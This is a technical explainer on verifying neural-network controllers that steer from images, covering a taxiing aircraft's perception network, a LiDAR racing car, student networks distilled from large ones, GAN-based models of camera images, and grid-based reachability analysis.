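3. They divide it into 128 boxes of 16 × 16 pixels, and replace each box by the average of its 16 brightest pixels.
4. They shift all the values so that their average is 0.5, which helps the network cope with different lighting.

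Averaging only the brightest pixels keeps the painted lines visible. The researchers also hoped that a smaller network with a smaller input would be more robust to small changes in the pixels.

The accuracy figures in the table do not show which network is better, because TaxiNet's are errors on single images, while the tiny network's is the result of many corrections by the closed loop. Păsăreanu and colleagues also sorted TaxiNet's estimates into five bands of position and three of heading. The estimates fell in the right band for 62% of the positions and 70% of the headings. The tiny network's simulations ran only between 9 am and 3 pm, which excludes the dim early light that caused trouble for TaxiNet in tests by Fremont and colleagues.

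The mismatch between the two networks has not been bounded, so a proof about the tiny one doesn't cover TaxiNet. TaxiNet's average errors, 1.185 m and 7.86°, suggest that even a correct bound might be too large to be useful. With the control law above, errors of that size in the same direction change the steering angle by 4.3°. If they persisted, the aircraft would settle 5.9 m from the centreline, and ε has to cover the largest error, not just the average. Boeing's aircraft has its own controller, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

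### A racing car that measures distances

One way to define the sensor's readings is to replace the camera with a simpler sensor. LiDAR measures distances with laser beams, and in a plain hallway the length of each beam can be calculated from the positions of the car and the walls. If a wall is at perpendicular distance d from the car and a beam meets it at an angle α from the perpendicular, the beam's length is d/cos α.

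Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, used this formula to verify a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives around a square of hallways. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but they gave their networks only 21, 41 or 61. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units and steered up to 15° either way. The car ran at constant throttle and reached about 2.4 m/s. They checked whether a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to turn one corner.

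The verifier Verisig proved this for 7 of the 12 networks with 21 rays. Four proofs did not finish, and the software crashed on the remaining network. For one 64 × 64 network with 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces the researchers had divided the strip into, taking an average of 3.3 hours each. It could not verify either network with 61 rays.

The networks took only about 10% of the time. Most of the rest was spent on the car's motion and the LiDAR readings. Near a corner, a ray may hit one wall or another depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier has to follow each case separately.

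The researchers then ran all 12 controllers with 21 rays on the real car, ten times in each of two settings. First they covered most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway, and then they left the hallway as it was. Adding up their results for the verified and unverified controllers gives these totals:

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
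| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, the verified controllers did not do meaningfully better than the others. In the unmodified hallway, one verified controller was safe in none of its ten runs and another in two. The proofs had assumed that every ray measures the distance to the wall. A ray that hits a reflective surface may not return, and the car then registers open space where there is a wall. Covering the surfaces did not remove all of these faults, and the remaining ones caused the crashes in the covered hallway.

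How easily a controller was proved safe may have been more informative than whether it was proved safe at all. Verisig proved five controllers safe with the strip divided into 0.5 cm pieces, and these were safe in 45 of 50 runs in the unmodified hallway. The two that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 2 of 20. Loose bounds can indicate that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input, which would also make it vulnerable to bad readings. But the two groups were also trained with different algorithms. The controller on which the software crashed was trained with the same algorithm as the first five, and it was safe in 9 of 10 runs without any proof.

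Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, but could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) changed the sensor model instead. They kept the ideal rays and used real scans to train a classifier that predicts which rays will fail. They then verified the car under the predicted faults, with an extra network that cleans up the scan before it reaches the controller.

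### Small controllers that imitate a large one

*Distillation* trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) used it to replace an image-based controller with students that read the system's state, and then estimated the mismatch between the students and the controller. They tested this on three simulated systems: a pendulum to hold upright, an underpowered car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, and a cart that balances a pole. Each teacher reads a 64 × 64 image together with a velocity and has 10 or 12 convolutional layers, while each student has two layers of 20 units.

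The student is trained to match the teacher's commands and to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its command can change as the state changes. A small constant helps the verifier compute tight sets. When the two goals conflict, a training step improves the match as far as it can without raising the constant. A single student could not imitate the teacher well everywhere, so the researchers split the starting states into regions and trained a student for each. They used four regions for the pendulum and the cart and ten for the car.

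To estimate the mismatch, they divided the starting states further, into 64 squares for the pendulum. In each square they drew 60 random starting states, recorded the largest mismatch during each run, and took the third largest of the 60 values as the bound. This method is called *conformal prediction*. If a 61st run comes from the same distribution, its largest mismatch is equally likely to have any rank among the 61 values, so it exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 3/61, or 4.9%.

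They used the bound in two ways. The first method compares the two controllers' commands and widens each action interval, as in the ε argument. The second compares the states the controllers lead to and widens the student's reachable sets directly. The table shows how much of the truly safe starting area each method verified, alongside the result for a method that only samples runs of the teacher. A small cell of starting states counted as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal.

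| System | Sampling only | Widened commands | Widened reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 40.5% | 79.4% |
| Car on a hill | 46.9% | 26.6% | 72.1% |
| Cart and pole | 67.0% | 72.4% | 74.5% |

Widening the commands probably did worse because the verifier adds the largest mismatch at every step, while real mismatches partly cancel out. With either way of widening, at least 97.9% of the cells the method declared safe were actually safe, above the 95% the researchers had asked for.

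The paper's theorems are stronger than the sampling justifies. They state that, with probability at least 95%, the widened sets contain every trajectory of the teacher from the region, but conformal prediction only covers one new starting state drawn at random. Suppose the student matches the teacher perfectly from 97% of the starting states and fails badly from the other 3%. About 73% of samples of 60 states would contain at most two of the bad ones, in which case the bound would be zero and the widened sets would contain none of the bad trajectories. The method does establish that the trajectory from a randomly chosen start stays within the widened sets at least 95% of the time, which is weaker than a proof that covers every start.

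Geng and colleagues also assume that each state produces exactly one image, which removes e from the loop. They tested this assumption by adding random noise to the state before rendering each image. At the higher noise level they reported, the share of the hill car's safe area that they could verify with widened commands fell from 26.6% to 6.6%. Precision hardly changed, so the noise mainly reduced how much the method could verify.

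### Smaller versions of driving networks

A student can also still take the camera image as input but have fewer layers than its teacher. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), Shriver, Xu and colleagues built a tool that removes or shrinks layers and trains the smaller network by distillation. One test case was DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that steers a car from camera images. They checked ten properties, each requiring the steering angle to stay within 10° of the correct one when no pixel of a particular test image changes by more than 2.

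On the original network, the verifier Neurify spent an average of 5.6 hours on each property and settled none of them. The researchers then tried smaller versions:

- Removing two dense layers left 81,405 neurons. Neurify proved all ten properties in just under three hours each, and the mean squared difference from the original was 0.003.
- Removing four convolutional layers left 56,621 neurons. Neurify again proved all ten properties, and the difference was 0.008.
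- Keeping only one layer besides the output made the proofs take seconds, but the difference rose to 0.062.

The first version has only 1.5% fewer neurons than the original, so the removed layers affected verification far more than their neuron count suggests.

These differences are too large for proofs about the student to apply to the original. If the angles are in radians, as is usual for this data set, 0.003 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3°, and single images can differ by much more. On the same image, the student could be 5° from the correct angle and the original 12° away, so the student would satisfy the property and the original would violate it. Shriver and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee equivalent networks. They propose putting the student in the vehicle if it is accurate enough, so that the proof applies to the network that drives.

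The approach was less successful on DroNet, a drone controller with more than 475,000 neurons. Given a day for each of 20 properties, the verifier Planet settled none on the original network. It settled three after the researchers removed most of the network's layers and reduced its input from 200 × 200 to 10 × 10 pixels.

### When a small network is worth verifying

Small networks are easiest to justify when the vehicle will use the same network that was verified, because there is then no mismatch between two networks to bound. The proof still depends on which inputs it allows. The ACAS Xu networks were intended for this kind of use, and the tiny taxiing network steered its simulated aircraft well with 32 units.

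Small networks also let a verifier find worst cases precisely enough for researchers to explain them. Julian and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to find the most harmful small disturbance of each image. The disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway and had the most effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. When the researchers repeated the test from different points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed at a gap. This gives a designer a specific weakness to fix.

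Tool developers also benefit, even if nobody deploys the network. Work on the LiDAR car showed that a verifier could spend far more time on the sensor model than on the network. Testing the network alone would not have revealed this.

The main objection is that a small network can fail in different situations from the large one. The tiny network's version of a taxiing image keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each 256-pixel box, so a dark tyre mark or a shadow can cover the other 240 without changing the result. TaxiNet receives the whole picture, and the aircraft's shadow did disturb it. A bright reflection that fills 16 pixels can also turn a whole box white for the tiny network. A proof about the tiny network therefore can't rule out TaxiNet's trouble with shadows, and a failure of the tiny network may not occur in TaxiNet.

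Distillation only partly reduces such differences. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that it often transfers little of the teacher's behaviour, and that when it transfers a lot, it passes on the teacher's errors disproportionately. Inherited errors are harmful in a deployed student but useful in a stand-in, because a proof about the stand-in should fail wherever the large network would fail. Weak transfer is therefore the greater problem for verification. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) adds that a student can match its teacher's accuracy without being equally well calibrated, so its stated confidence may not match how often it is right. This matters if the vehicle slows down or alerts a person when its network is unsure.

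Any bound on the mismatch also applies only to the version of the large network that the researchers measured. Developers retrain perception networks as new data arrive, and each new version needs a new bound. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between versions as an open question, with only preliminary results so far.

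## Training a GAN to replace the camera

A small perception network is easier to verify than a large one, but verifying it still requires specifying which images it can receive. For the taxiing aircraft, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* proposed defining these images with a generative adversarial network (GAN).

### Two networks with opposing losses

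A GAN consists of a generator and a discriminator, which train together. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator Q takes in an image o, either a real one from the training data or a generated one, and outputs the probability that it is real. Its usual loss is

L_Q = −E[log Q(o)] − E[log(1 − Q(G(z)))]

where E is the average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The loss is low when Q is close to 1 for real images and close to 0 for generated ones. The generator's loss is

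L_G = E[log(1 − Q(G(z)))]

and training alternates between the two networks. A generated image that gets a rating of 0.1 contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, to L_G. One that gets 0.9 contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. The generator therefore lowers its loss by producing images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The gradient shows how each pixel would have to change to raise the rating, so nobody has to write down what makes a runway image realistic. If the generated images had exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 every time.

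Katz and colleagues print the discriminator's loss differently, as the average of log(1 − Q) over real images plus the average of log Q over generated ones. This loss also favours right answers, but it pushes Q towards 0 or 1 instead of 0.5 when an image is equally likely to be real or generated. The printed formula is probably a mistake.

### Images for a given state

An ordinary GAN produces runway images from anywhere on the runway. A verifier needs the images for a particular state s, so the researchers used a conditional GAN (cGAN), in which both networks also receive the state:

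L_G = E[log(1 − Q(G(s, z), s))]

The discriminator also needs s as an input, because otherwise the generator could ignore s. A sharp picture of the runway from 5 m left of the centreline should get a low rating if it is labelled as 3 m right.

The random inputs z, known as *latent variables*, account for differences between images taken at the same state. For example, the camera may show a painted dash of the centreline or the gap between two dashes, depending on how far the aircraft has rolled. The equations of motion don't depend on the distance rolled, so the state doesn't include it. If s were its only input, the generator could produce only one image per state, and a proof would cover only that image.

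Training does not assign a meaning to each latent variable. One might slide the dashes along the runway, or both might do so together. Akinwande and colleagues object that a range of latent values therefore does not correspond to a clear range of conditions, which is one reason researchers later looked for other surrogates.

### Joining the generator to the controller

The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can run as one network:

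h(s, z) = C(G(s, z))

For the taxiing aircraft, h has four inputs: the crosstrack position, the heading error and two latent variables. The controller alone has 128. A verifier can now bound the steering angle over a box of states and all values of the latent variables. In the closed-loop equation, G(s, z) replaces the camera P(x, e), and a square of latent values replaces the undefined set of conditions e.

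The image is now an inner layer of h, so the pixels stay linked to one another. If the aircraft moves sideways, for example, a painted line may leave one pixel and enter the next, so the first darkens as the second brightens. A verifier that computed a separate range for each pixel and then examined the controller on the resulting box would have to allow images in which both pixels are bright, or neither is, and would lose much of the benefit of the generator. Linear relaxation of h as a whole keeps part of the link, and splitting the four inputs into smaller ranges recovers more of it.

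Replacing the camera with a generator makes the network to be verified larger. The controller has 32 ReLU units, while the generator that Katz et al. verified has 1,024, so the generator makes up most of the network that the verifier analyses.

### Ten thousand images of one runway

Katz and colleagues collected their training data in the X-Plane 11 simulator. They drew 10,000 states at random, with positions up to 11 m either side of the centreline and heading errors up to 30° either way, and saved one image for each. All the images come from a 200 m stretch starting about 300 m down one runway. They then reduced the images to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels with the same steps that Julian and colleagues used for the controller.

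The training images are sparse, with fewer than eight on average in a patch of states 1 m wide and 1° high, each from a random point along the 200 m. It is very unlikely that any two images share exactly the same state, so the generator has to use images from neighbouring states to learn how images at one state can differ. The latent variables were meant to capture only the effects of distance along the runway. The paper leaves other weather and other times of day to future work, although dim light and shadows were what disturbed TaxiNet.

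The first generator was convolutional. One layer expanded the state into 992 numbers, and another expanded the latent variables into 32. Convolutional layers then built the image from all 1,024. In the discriminator, an extra layer turned the state into an 8 × 16 grid, which was added to the image as a second channel.

The latent variables were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which suits a verifier because all possible values fill a square. Many generative models instead use normally distributed latent variables, which are unbounded, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

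GAN training is often unstable because each network's task changes as the other learns. The researchers therefore used spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of the discriminator can amplify a change in its input. They also added a penalty that keeps the generator's weight matrices close to orthogonal. Training made 750 passes through the data in batches of 256, or about 29,000 batches in total.

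### Distilling the generator into a ReLU network

Most verifiers at the time accepted only fully connected networks with ReLU or similar units. Katz and colleagues therefore distilled the convolutional generator into a network with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. They chose this size because it was large enough for realistic images and small enough for their verifier. The student learned to minimise

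(1/N) Σ ‖G_conv(s_i, z_i) − G_ReLU(s_i, z_i)‖₁ − λ Q(G_ReLU(s_i, z_i), s_i)

The first part of the loss adds up the absolute differences between the teacher's pixels and the student's. The second rewards images that the trained discriminator rates highly, with a weight of λ = 0.007 chosen by a rough search. If the rating Q is a probability, the reward is at most 0.007 per image, no more than the penalty for a 0.007 error in a single pixel, so the student mainly learns to copy the teacher. Training examples are unlimited, since the teacher can produce an image for any s and z.

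The important measure is how closely the ReLU generator matches the real images. Unlike a stand-in controller, it doesn't need a bound on its mismatch with its teacher, the convolutional generator, because the teacher never flies the aircraft and only approximates the camera.

Distillation is less necessary with current verifiers, which can handle the much larger generators in the VNN-COMP 2026 cGAN benchmark, at least for small input ranges.

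### Mode collapse

The researchers also tried training a ReLU generator against the discriminator they already had, without showing the generator the teacher's images. The generator appeared to produce only views from between the dashes of the centreline. This is an example of *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only a small part of the variety in its training data.

The loss allows this because L_G averages over the images the generator produces and has no term for real images it never produces. The generator can therefore achieve a low loss by producing only a few kinds of image that reliably get high ratings. The supervised student, by contrast, has to match a particular teacher image for every s and z, including the images with dashes, though it can still inherit omissions from its teacher.

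Mode collapse is especially harmful in verification because having fewer images at each state narrows the range of steering angles, which makes a proof easier. If a controller mistook the painted dashes for the edge of the runway, a proof that used the collapsed generator could miss the problem. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the generator is good, and researchers have to check the generator separately.

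Katz and colleagues compared their generators with a recall metric, which measures how close a generator can come to each training image. The supervised network did clearly better, and they used it from then on. They also simulated the taxiing aircraft from nine starting positions, once with real images and once with generated ones, and the paths were similar.

### Why the latent range shrank from 1 to 0.8

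The first verification results revealed the opposite fault in the supervised generator. It often produced images with artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range. The researchers therefore limited both latent variables to values between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the square.

Such artefacts are easy to overlook in training because the losses are averages, which hardly change if one latent value in a hundred gives a distorted picture. But a proof has to cover every latent value in the range, so a single distorted picture that makes the controller steer the wrong way can prevent it. The edges of the range are a likely place for such pictures, since the generator has training examples on only one side of each edge.

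Narrowing the latent range is reasonable if it removes only images that no camera would take, but the researchers did it after seeing the verification results, and removing images can only make a safety property easier to prove. If some real view can be generated only with a latent value of 0.9, the proof no longer covers that view. The recall metric did not get significantly worse, so the cut probably removed little of the real variety on this stretch of runway. With the smaller range, the verifier could show that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small.

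Ma and colleagues later used a cGAN in the same role for a simulated aircraft landing and for lane following with a simulated car and a small physical one. They also used the cGAN to train the controller. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can compute differentiable bounds, and training can use the gradients of these bounds to adjust the controller's weights so that the bounds tighten and the controller becomes easier to verify.

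### Generative models as specifications for a single image

Other researchers have used generative models to define the inputs of image classifiers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow, 2019) proposed this to check robustness on more than a finite set of test images. The proofs again concern a generator joined to a second network, but they cover only a single decision.

The simplest set of inputs is a line. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) used an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few latent variables and a decoder turns them back into an image. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and drew a straight line between the two points in latent space. Decoding the points along the line gives a head that gradually turns. They then proved that a network that detects 40 attributes, such as baldness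 or glasses, gives the same output for 32 of them along the whole line.

Most verifiers fail on such a line if they process it in one piece. They enclose the images in a convex set, which contains the average of any two of its members. The average of a face turned left and a face turned right is a double exposure, and the detector's output for it can be anything. Mirman and colleagues instead followed the line through the network. Each ReLU layer bends it into more segments, and their method replaces short neighbouring segments with boxes before there are too many to track. The method needs a one-dimensional set, but h has four inputs. Katz and her co-authors used convex sets, but their verifier first splits the inputs into small pieces. The images within a piece are then nearly the same, so their average closely resembles them.

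A decoder can also represent all the inputs that a network is likely to receive. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) placed the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) in front of a network that classifies clothing. The VAE's latent variables roughly follow a normal distribution. One of the 20 properties they tested requires any image classified as a sneaker to score higher as a sandal than as a shirt. Counterexamples found without the decoder looked like noise or shapeless blocks, while most of those found with it somewhat resembled clothes. With the decoder, the verifier nnenum also proved 25 cases, counting repeated runs, whereas the researchers had expected few or no proofs without it.

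Those proofs cover little, because Toledo and colleagues gave the decoder only two latent variables and 24 hidden units so that every verifier could handle it. They let each latent variable range from −3 to 3. With two variables, this box contains 99.5% of the values from the normal distribution, but with the 512 variables they used for the drone controller DroNet, it would contain only about 25%. They searched for counterexamples for DroNet but attempted no proofs, since the verifiers could not handle networks of that size.

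Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a generator that takes a given image and latent variables and applies a learned change, such as fog. The verifier checks whether the classifier's answer stays correct for all latent values up to a size δ. For handwritten digits slanted by a shear, it proved this for 76 of 100 images with δ = 0.1 but only 4 with δ = 0.2. For changes in brightness, it proved this for 89 of 100 with δ = 0.5. These results can't show which change is more dangerous, because δ is a distance in latent space and means something different for each generator.

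Image generators usually end in a sigmoid or tanh function, which keeps pixel values in range but is hard to bound tightly with straight lines. Toledo and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with an approximation made of ReLUs. Wu and colleagues kept the sigmoid, and their method adds tighter lines around any counterexample that the real network does not reproduce, then runs the verifier again. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* included a benchmark of this kind with sheared digits.

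Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, identify two problems with putting a decoder in front of the classifier. The decoder adds to the verifier's work, and if it fails to reproduce some variation, the proof wrongly implies that the classifier is robust to it. They therefore leave the decoder out of the proof and instead attach a small invertible network to an inner layer of the classifier, where they define the latent set. The verifier then only has to handle the inverse of this small network and the classifier's last layers.

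The approaches were compared on 100 questions about whether a classifier's answer stays the same as a face turns. With one decoder, the verifier proved 64 and left 7 undecided. With a much larger decoder, whose images were slightly better, it proved none and left 58 undecided. Without a decoder, it proved 99, in 0.4 seconds each, but this approach relies on the classifier's own early layers to define which inputs the proof covers. Only 34% of the counterexamples on the face data turned into images that the full network got wrong, though for the rest, a short search nearby found a valid counterexample.

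### From one image to a closed loop

As with the ACAS Xu networks, a proof about one decision does not show that a whole run is safe. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, similarly distinguishes a rule for when an aircraft should descend from the requirement that two aircraft don't collide.

Checking a property of single images requires knowing the correct output. For example, a classifier should still detect glasses when the head turns, and still recognise a 7 when it is slanted. Steering often has no single correct command. An aircraft near the centreline can steer the wrong way for a second and recover, but the same error near the edge may take it off the runway. A closed-loop proof allows the first error and rejects the second because it uses the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft goes.

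This requires the generator to model more than one photograph's variations, because each command leads to new states and the verifier needs images for all of them. The latent variables must also be free to change at every step, so the verifier covers sequences of dashes and gaps that no rolling aircraft would encounter. Including them keeps the proof valid for every real sequence but makes it harder to obtain.

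Waite and colleagues combine the two lines of work. They start from a clean simulated image of a car on a hill and add a learned model of blur and contrast, an idea they take partly from work on single images. They then verify in the closed loop that the car still reaches its goal.

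## From bounds on one step to a guarantee over time

With the generator and the controller joined into one network, a verifier can bound the steering angle for a small set of states. A taxi run consists of many steps, however, and the states at each step depend on the steering at the step before. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* handles this by laying a grid over the state space and working out where the aircraft can go from each cell:

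1. Divide the positions from −11 to 11 m and the headings from −30° to 30° into 128 × 128 equal cells, or 16,384 in total.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all values of the latent variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every possible next state.
4. Record every cell that this box touches. These are the cell's successors.

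The result is a finite map with arrows from each cell to its successors. All the neural network verification happens in step 2, once per cell. Answering the safety questions then only requires following the arrows.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had already used such a map for networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Those networks choose from a short list of advisories, so a verifier can check whether each advisory can occur in a cell. A steering angle is continuous, so the taxiing method looks for the smallest and largest angles the network can output in a cell.

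### Bounding the steering angle with zonotopes

The bounds in step 2 come from DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). DeepZ encloses the values inside a network in a *zonotope*, which describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols. Each symbol ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if a = 2 + ε₁ and b = 1 + ε₁, then a ranges from 1 to 3 and b from 0 to 2. Interval arithmetic uses only these ranges, so it bounds a − b between −1 and 3. In the zonotope, the shared symbol cancels and a − b is exactly 1.

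Weighted sums keep this form, so a zonotope passes through the linear part of a layer without any loss. A ReLU unit whose input z can have either sign needs an approximation. If z lies between l and u, DeepZ uses

y = λz + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

where ε_new is a new noise symbol. In a plot of y against z, this is a parallelogram that contains the graph of the ReLU. Singh and colleagues show that this slope λ gives the parallelogram the smallest area. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through the case where z runs from −1 to 1, which gives y = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25ε_new. The parallelogram includes some negative outputs that a real ReLU can't produce.

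For the earlier two-unit network, h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x from −1 to 1, DeepZ shows that h is at most 0.875. This is tighter than the bound of 1 from interval arithmetic but looser than the 0.75 from linear relaxation with a tuned slope, because DeepZ fixes its slopes in advance.

The taxiing method tightens such bounds by splitting its inputs with branch and bound. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes how a closely related program, ZoPE, does this. To find the largest output over a box, ZoPE takes an upper bound from a zonotope and a lower bound from running the network at the centre of the box. If the gap is too large, it halves the box along its widest dimension.

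For the taxiing aircraft, each box has four inputs: the position, the heading and the two latent variables. The search stops when the gap is at most 0.0001, which is negligible for an angle of a few degrees. The result is still sound after stopping early, as long as the method keeps the outer bound and not the sampled value. Each cell needs two searches, one for each end of the range, so the whole grid needs 32,768.

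### One cell, one second later

Step 3 is simple because the equations of motion are monotone over the states in the grid. A larger position or heading gives a larger next position, and a larger heading or steering angle gives a larger next heading. Evaluating the equations twice, once at the cell's smallest position, heading and steering angle and once at the largest, therefore gives the whole box of next states.

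Each cell is 22/128 m wide, or about 17 cm, and 60/128 of a degree high, or about 0.47°. One of them covers positions from 2.922 to 3.094 m and headings from 0° to 0.469°. If perception is perfect, the control law φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ gives the sharpest turn at the far corner:

−0.74 × 3.094 − 0.44 × 0.469 = −2.50°

At the opposite corner, the steering angle is −0.74 × 2.922, or −2.16°. With the timing from Cai and colleagues, the aircraft holds its steering angle for 20 short steps. The box of next states comes from applying the equations of motion 20 times to the low corner with −2.50°, and 20 times to the high corner with −2.16°.

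Now suppose the perception network can be wrong by up to 0.3 m and 0.6°, the illustrative errors used earlier. These errors widen the range of steering angles by 0.49° at each end.

| | Perfect perception | Errors up to 0.3 m and 0.6° |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | −2.50° to −2.16° | −2.98° to −1.68° |
| Position after 1 s | 2.82 to 3.04 m | 2.80 to 3.07 m |
| Heading after 1 s | −2.50° to −1.69° | −2.98° to −1.21° |
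| Successor cells | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

The error makes the box 2.6 times as large. Most of the growth is in the heading, because steering changes the heading directly and the position only through the heading. The wider range of headings will widen the range of positions in the next second.

The actual method computes the steering range in each cell from the images that the generator can produce there, instead of assuming a fixed error. The range is wider where the perception network handles those images poorly. For one cell that Cai and colleagues tested with the real networks, the method found 18 successors.

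Assuming a fixed error can be much too pessimistic. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for a collision avoidance system, enlarging each cell by 5% of the distance to the other aircraft before bounding the network. The verifier took about a hundred times as long, and they could no longer prove safety. In many of the enlarged cells, the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so they had to include the possibility that the aircraft would keep switching between them until it collided.

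### Backward from the runway's edge

The backward recursion finds every cell from which the analysis can't rule out the aircraft leaving the runway. It adapts a method from *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021), which computes an upper bound on the probability of failure from each cell. That method assumes the worst command the verifier allows in the cell and, for each random outcome, the worst cell the vehicle could reach.

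The taxiing model has no random outcomes, so the bound for each cell is either 0 or 1. Let S(c) be the set of successors of cell c. The recursion is

F(c) = 1 if c contains a state more than 10 m from the centreline

F(c) = the largest F(c') among the cells c' in S(c), otherwise

All other cells start at 0, and the computer applies the second line repeatedly until nothing changes. In the first round it marks the cells that may lead off the runway in one second, in the next round those that may do so in two seconds, and so on. Marks never disappear and there are only 16,384 cells, so the process must end.

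A cell that still has F(c) = 0 at the end is permanently safe. All its successors also have F = 0, as do their successors, so no chain of arrows from that cell leads off the runway. The argument also requires treating a heading beyond 30° as a failure, since the grid has no cells there and the aircraft's later path would be unknown.

### Forward from a set of starting states

The backward recursion doesn't reveal where on the runway the aircraft ends up. For that, the forward recursion begins with R₀, the cells that overlap a chosen set of starting states, and follows the arrows:

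R_{k+1} = all successors of the cells in R_k

Each R_k contains the true reachable set at step k. If R_{k+1} equals R_k, every later set will also equal R_k, so a finite computation can cover unlimited time. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that the sets may instead cycle through a repeating sequence, although in their experiments the sets always stopped changing.

Both recursions use the same arrows, so a new set of starting states or a different runway width requires no further neural network verification. Changing the controller or generator does require more verification, because it changes the steering ranges.

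The grid is practical here because the state has only two variables. A third variable with 128 divisions would raise the number of cells to about 2.1 million, and a fourth to about 268 million. Julian and Kochenderfer used smaller cells near a possible collision and larger ones elsewhere. Even so, one of their systems, with three inputs per network, needed 74.1 million cells. Bounding its 40 networks took 14.8 billion verifier queries and 227 hours of processor time.

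### The guaranteed and the inconclusive starts

For the narrowed latent range, the backward recursion showed that every position on the runway is a safe start if the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for the remaining cells.

Some of these cells are truly unsafe. An aircraft that starts 9 m from the centreline and points 20° outwards gets a steering angle of −15.5° even with perfect perception. After one second it is 10.08 m out and still pointing away from the runway. No perception network could prevent this with the given control law.

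The researchers started the forward recursion from all positions within 10 m of the centreline and all headings within 10° of its direction. The reachable set shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method from the same starting states, the set stopped changing after 22 seconds and contained 661 cells, about 4% of the grid. The reason for the difference is unclear, but both runs show that the controller brings the aircraft close to the centreline and keeps it there. Later methods prove a smaller final set for the same aircraft.

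The aircraft may move anywhere within the final set, so the result does not show that it ends up exactly on the centreline or stops moving from side to side.

### Why an inconclusive cell may still be safe

A cell is inconclusive if some chain of arrows leads from it off the runway. Each arrow means that the analysis could not rule out a move from one cell to the next. But one move may end in a different part of a cell from where the next move must start, so perhaps no single run can follow the whole chain.

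Some arrows do not correspond to any possible move. In the worked example with perfect perception, the lowest heading in the box is −2.50°. Reaching it would require an aircraft that starts at a heading of 0° and steers at −2.50°, but only an aircraft with a heading of 0.47° steers that sharply. The lowest heading reachable from the cell is −2.29°. The error arises in step 3, which uses the range of steering angles without recording which state each angle belongs to.

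Rounding the box outwards to whole cells adds further states. The box ends at −2.50°, but the cells it touches extend to −2.81°, and the next step has to start from all of those cells. Over several steps, these additions can extend the computed set past the runway's edge even if every real run stays on the runway.

Julian and Kochenderfer ran into the same problem when they gave two aircraft equal speeds. The over-approximation let the other aircraft get slightly closer at each step, until it appeared to catch up. They concluded that reaching an unsafe cell does not prove the system unsafe. Katz likewise labels such cells "potentially unsafe" in her slides on the taxiing aircraft.

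Simulation can settle some of these cases. If a simulated run with generated images starts in an inconclusive cell and leaves the runway, the cell contains an unsafe starting state. If every simulated run from the cell stays on the runway, the cell remains inconclusive until someone finds tighter bounds. Akinwande and colleagues later made simulation the first step of their procedure and attempted proofs only for cells where no simulation failed.

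### What exactly was proved

The safety result applies to the system made of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion. For every starting state in a safe cell, and for every sequence of latent values

z₀, z₁, z₂, … with both latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 at every step,

the aircraft is within 10 m of the centreline at every step. In other words, the aircraft stays on the runway for every image that this generator can make in that latent range, even if an opponent who knows the aircraft's state picks the most harmful image each second.

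Because the analysis leaves the latent values free at every step, it may include the same harmful view many times in a row. If a gap between dashes makes the perception network misestimate the position, the analysis must allow for a gap in every image. A controller that recovers at each dash could therefore be safe on the runway even though the analysis is inconclusive for some cells.

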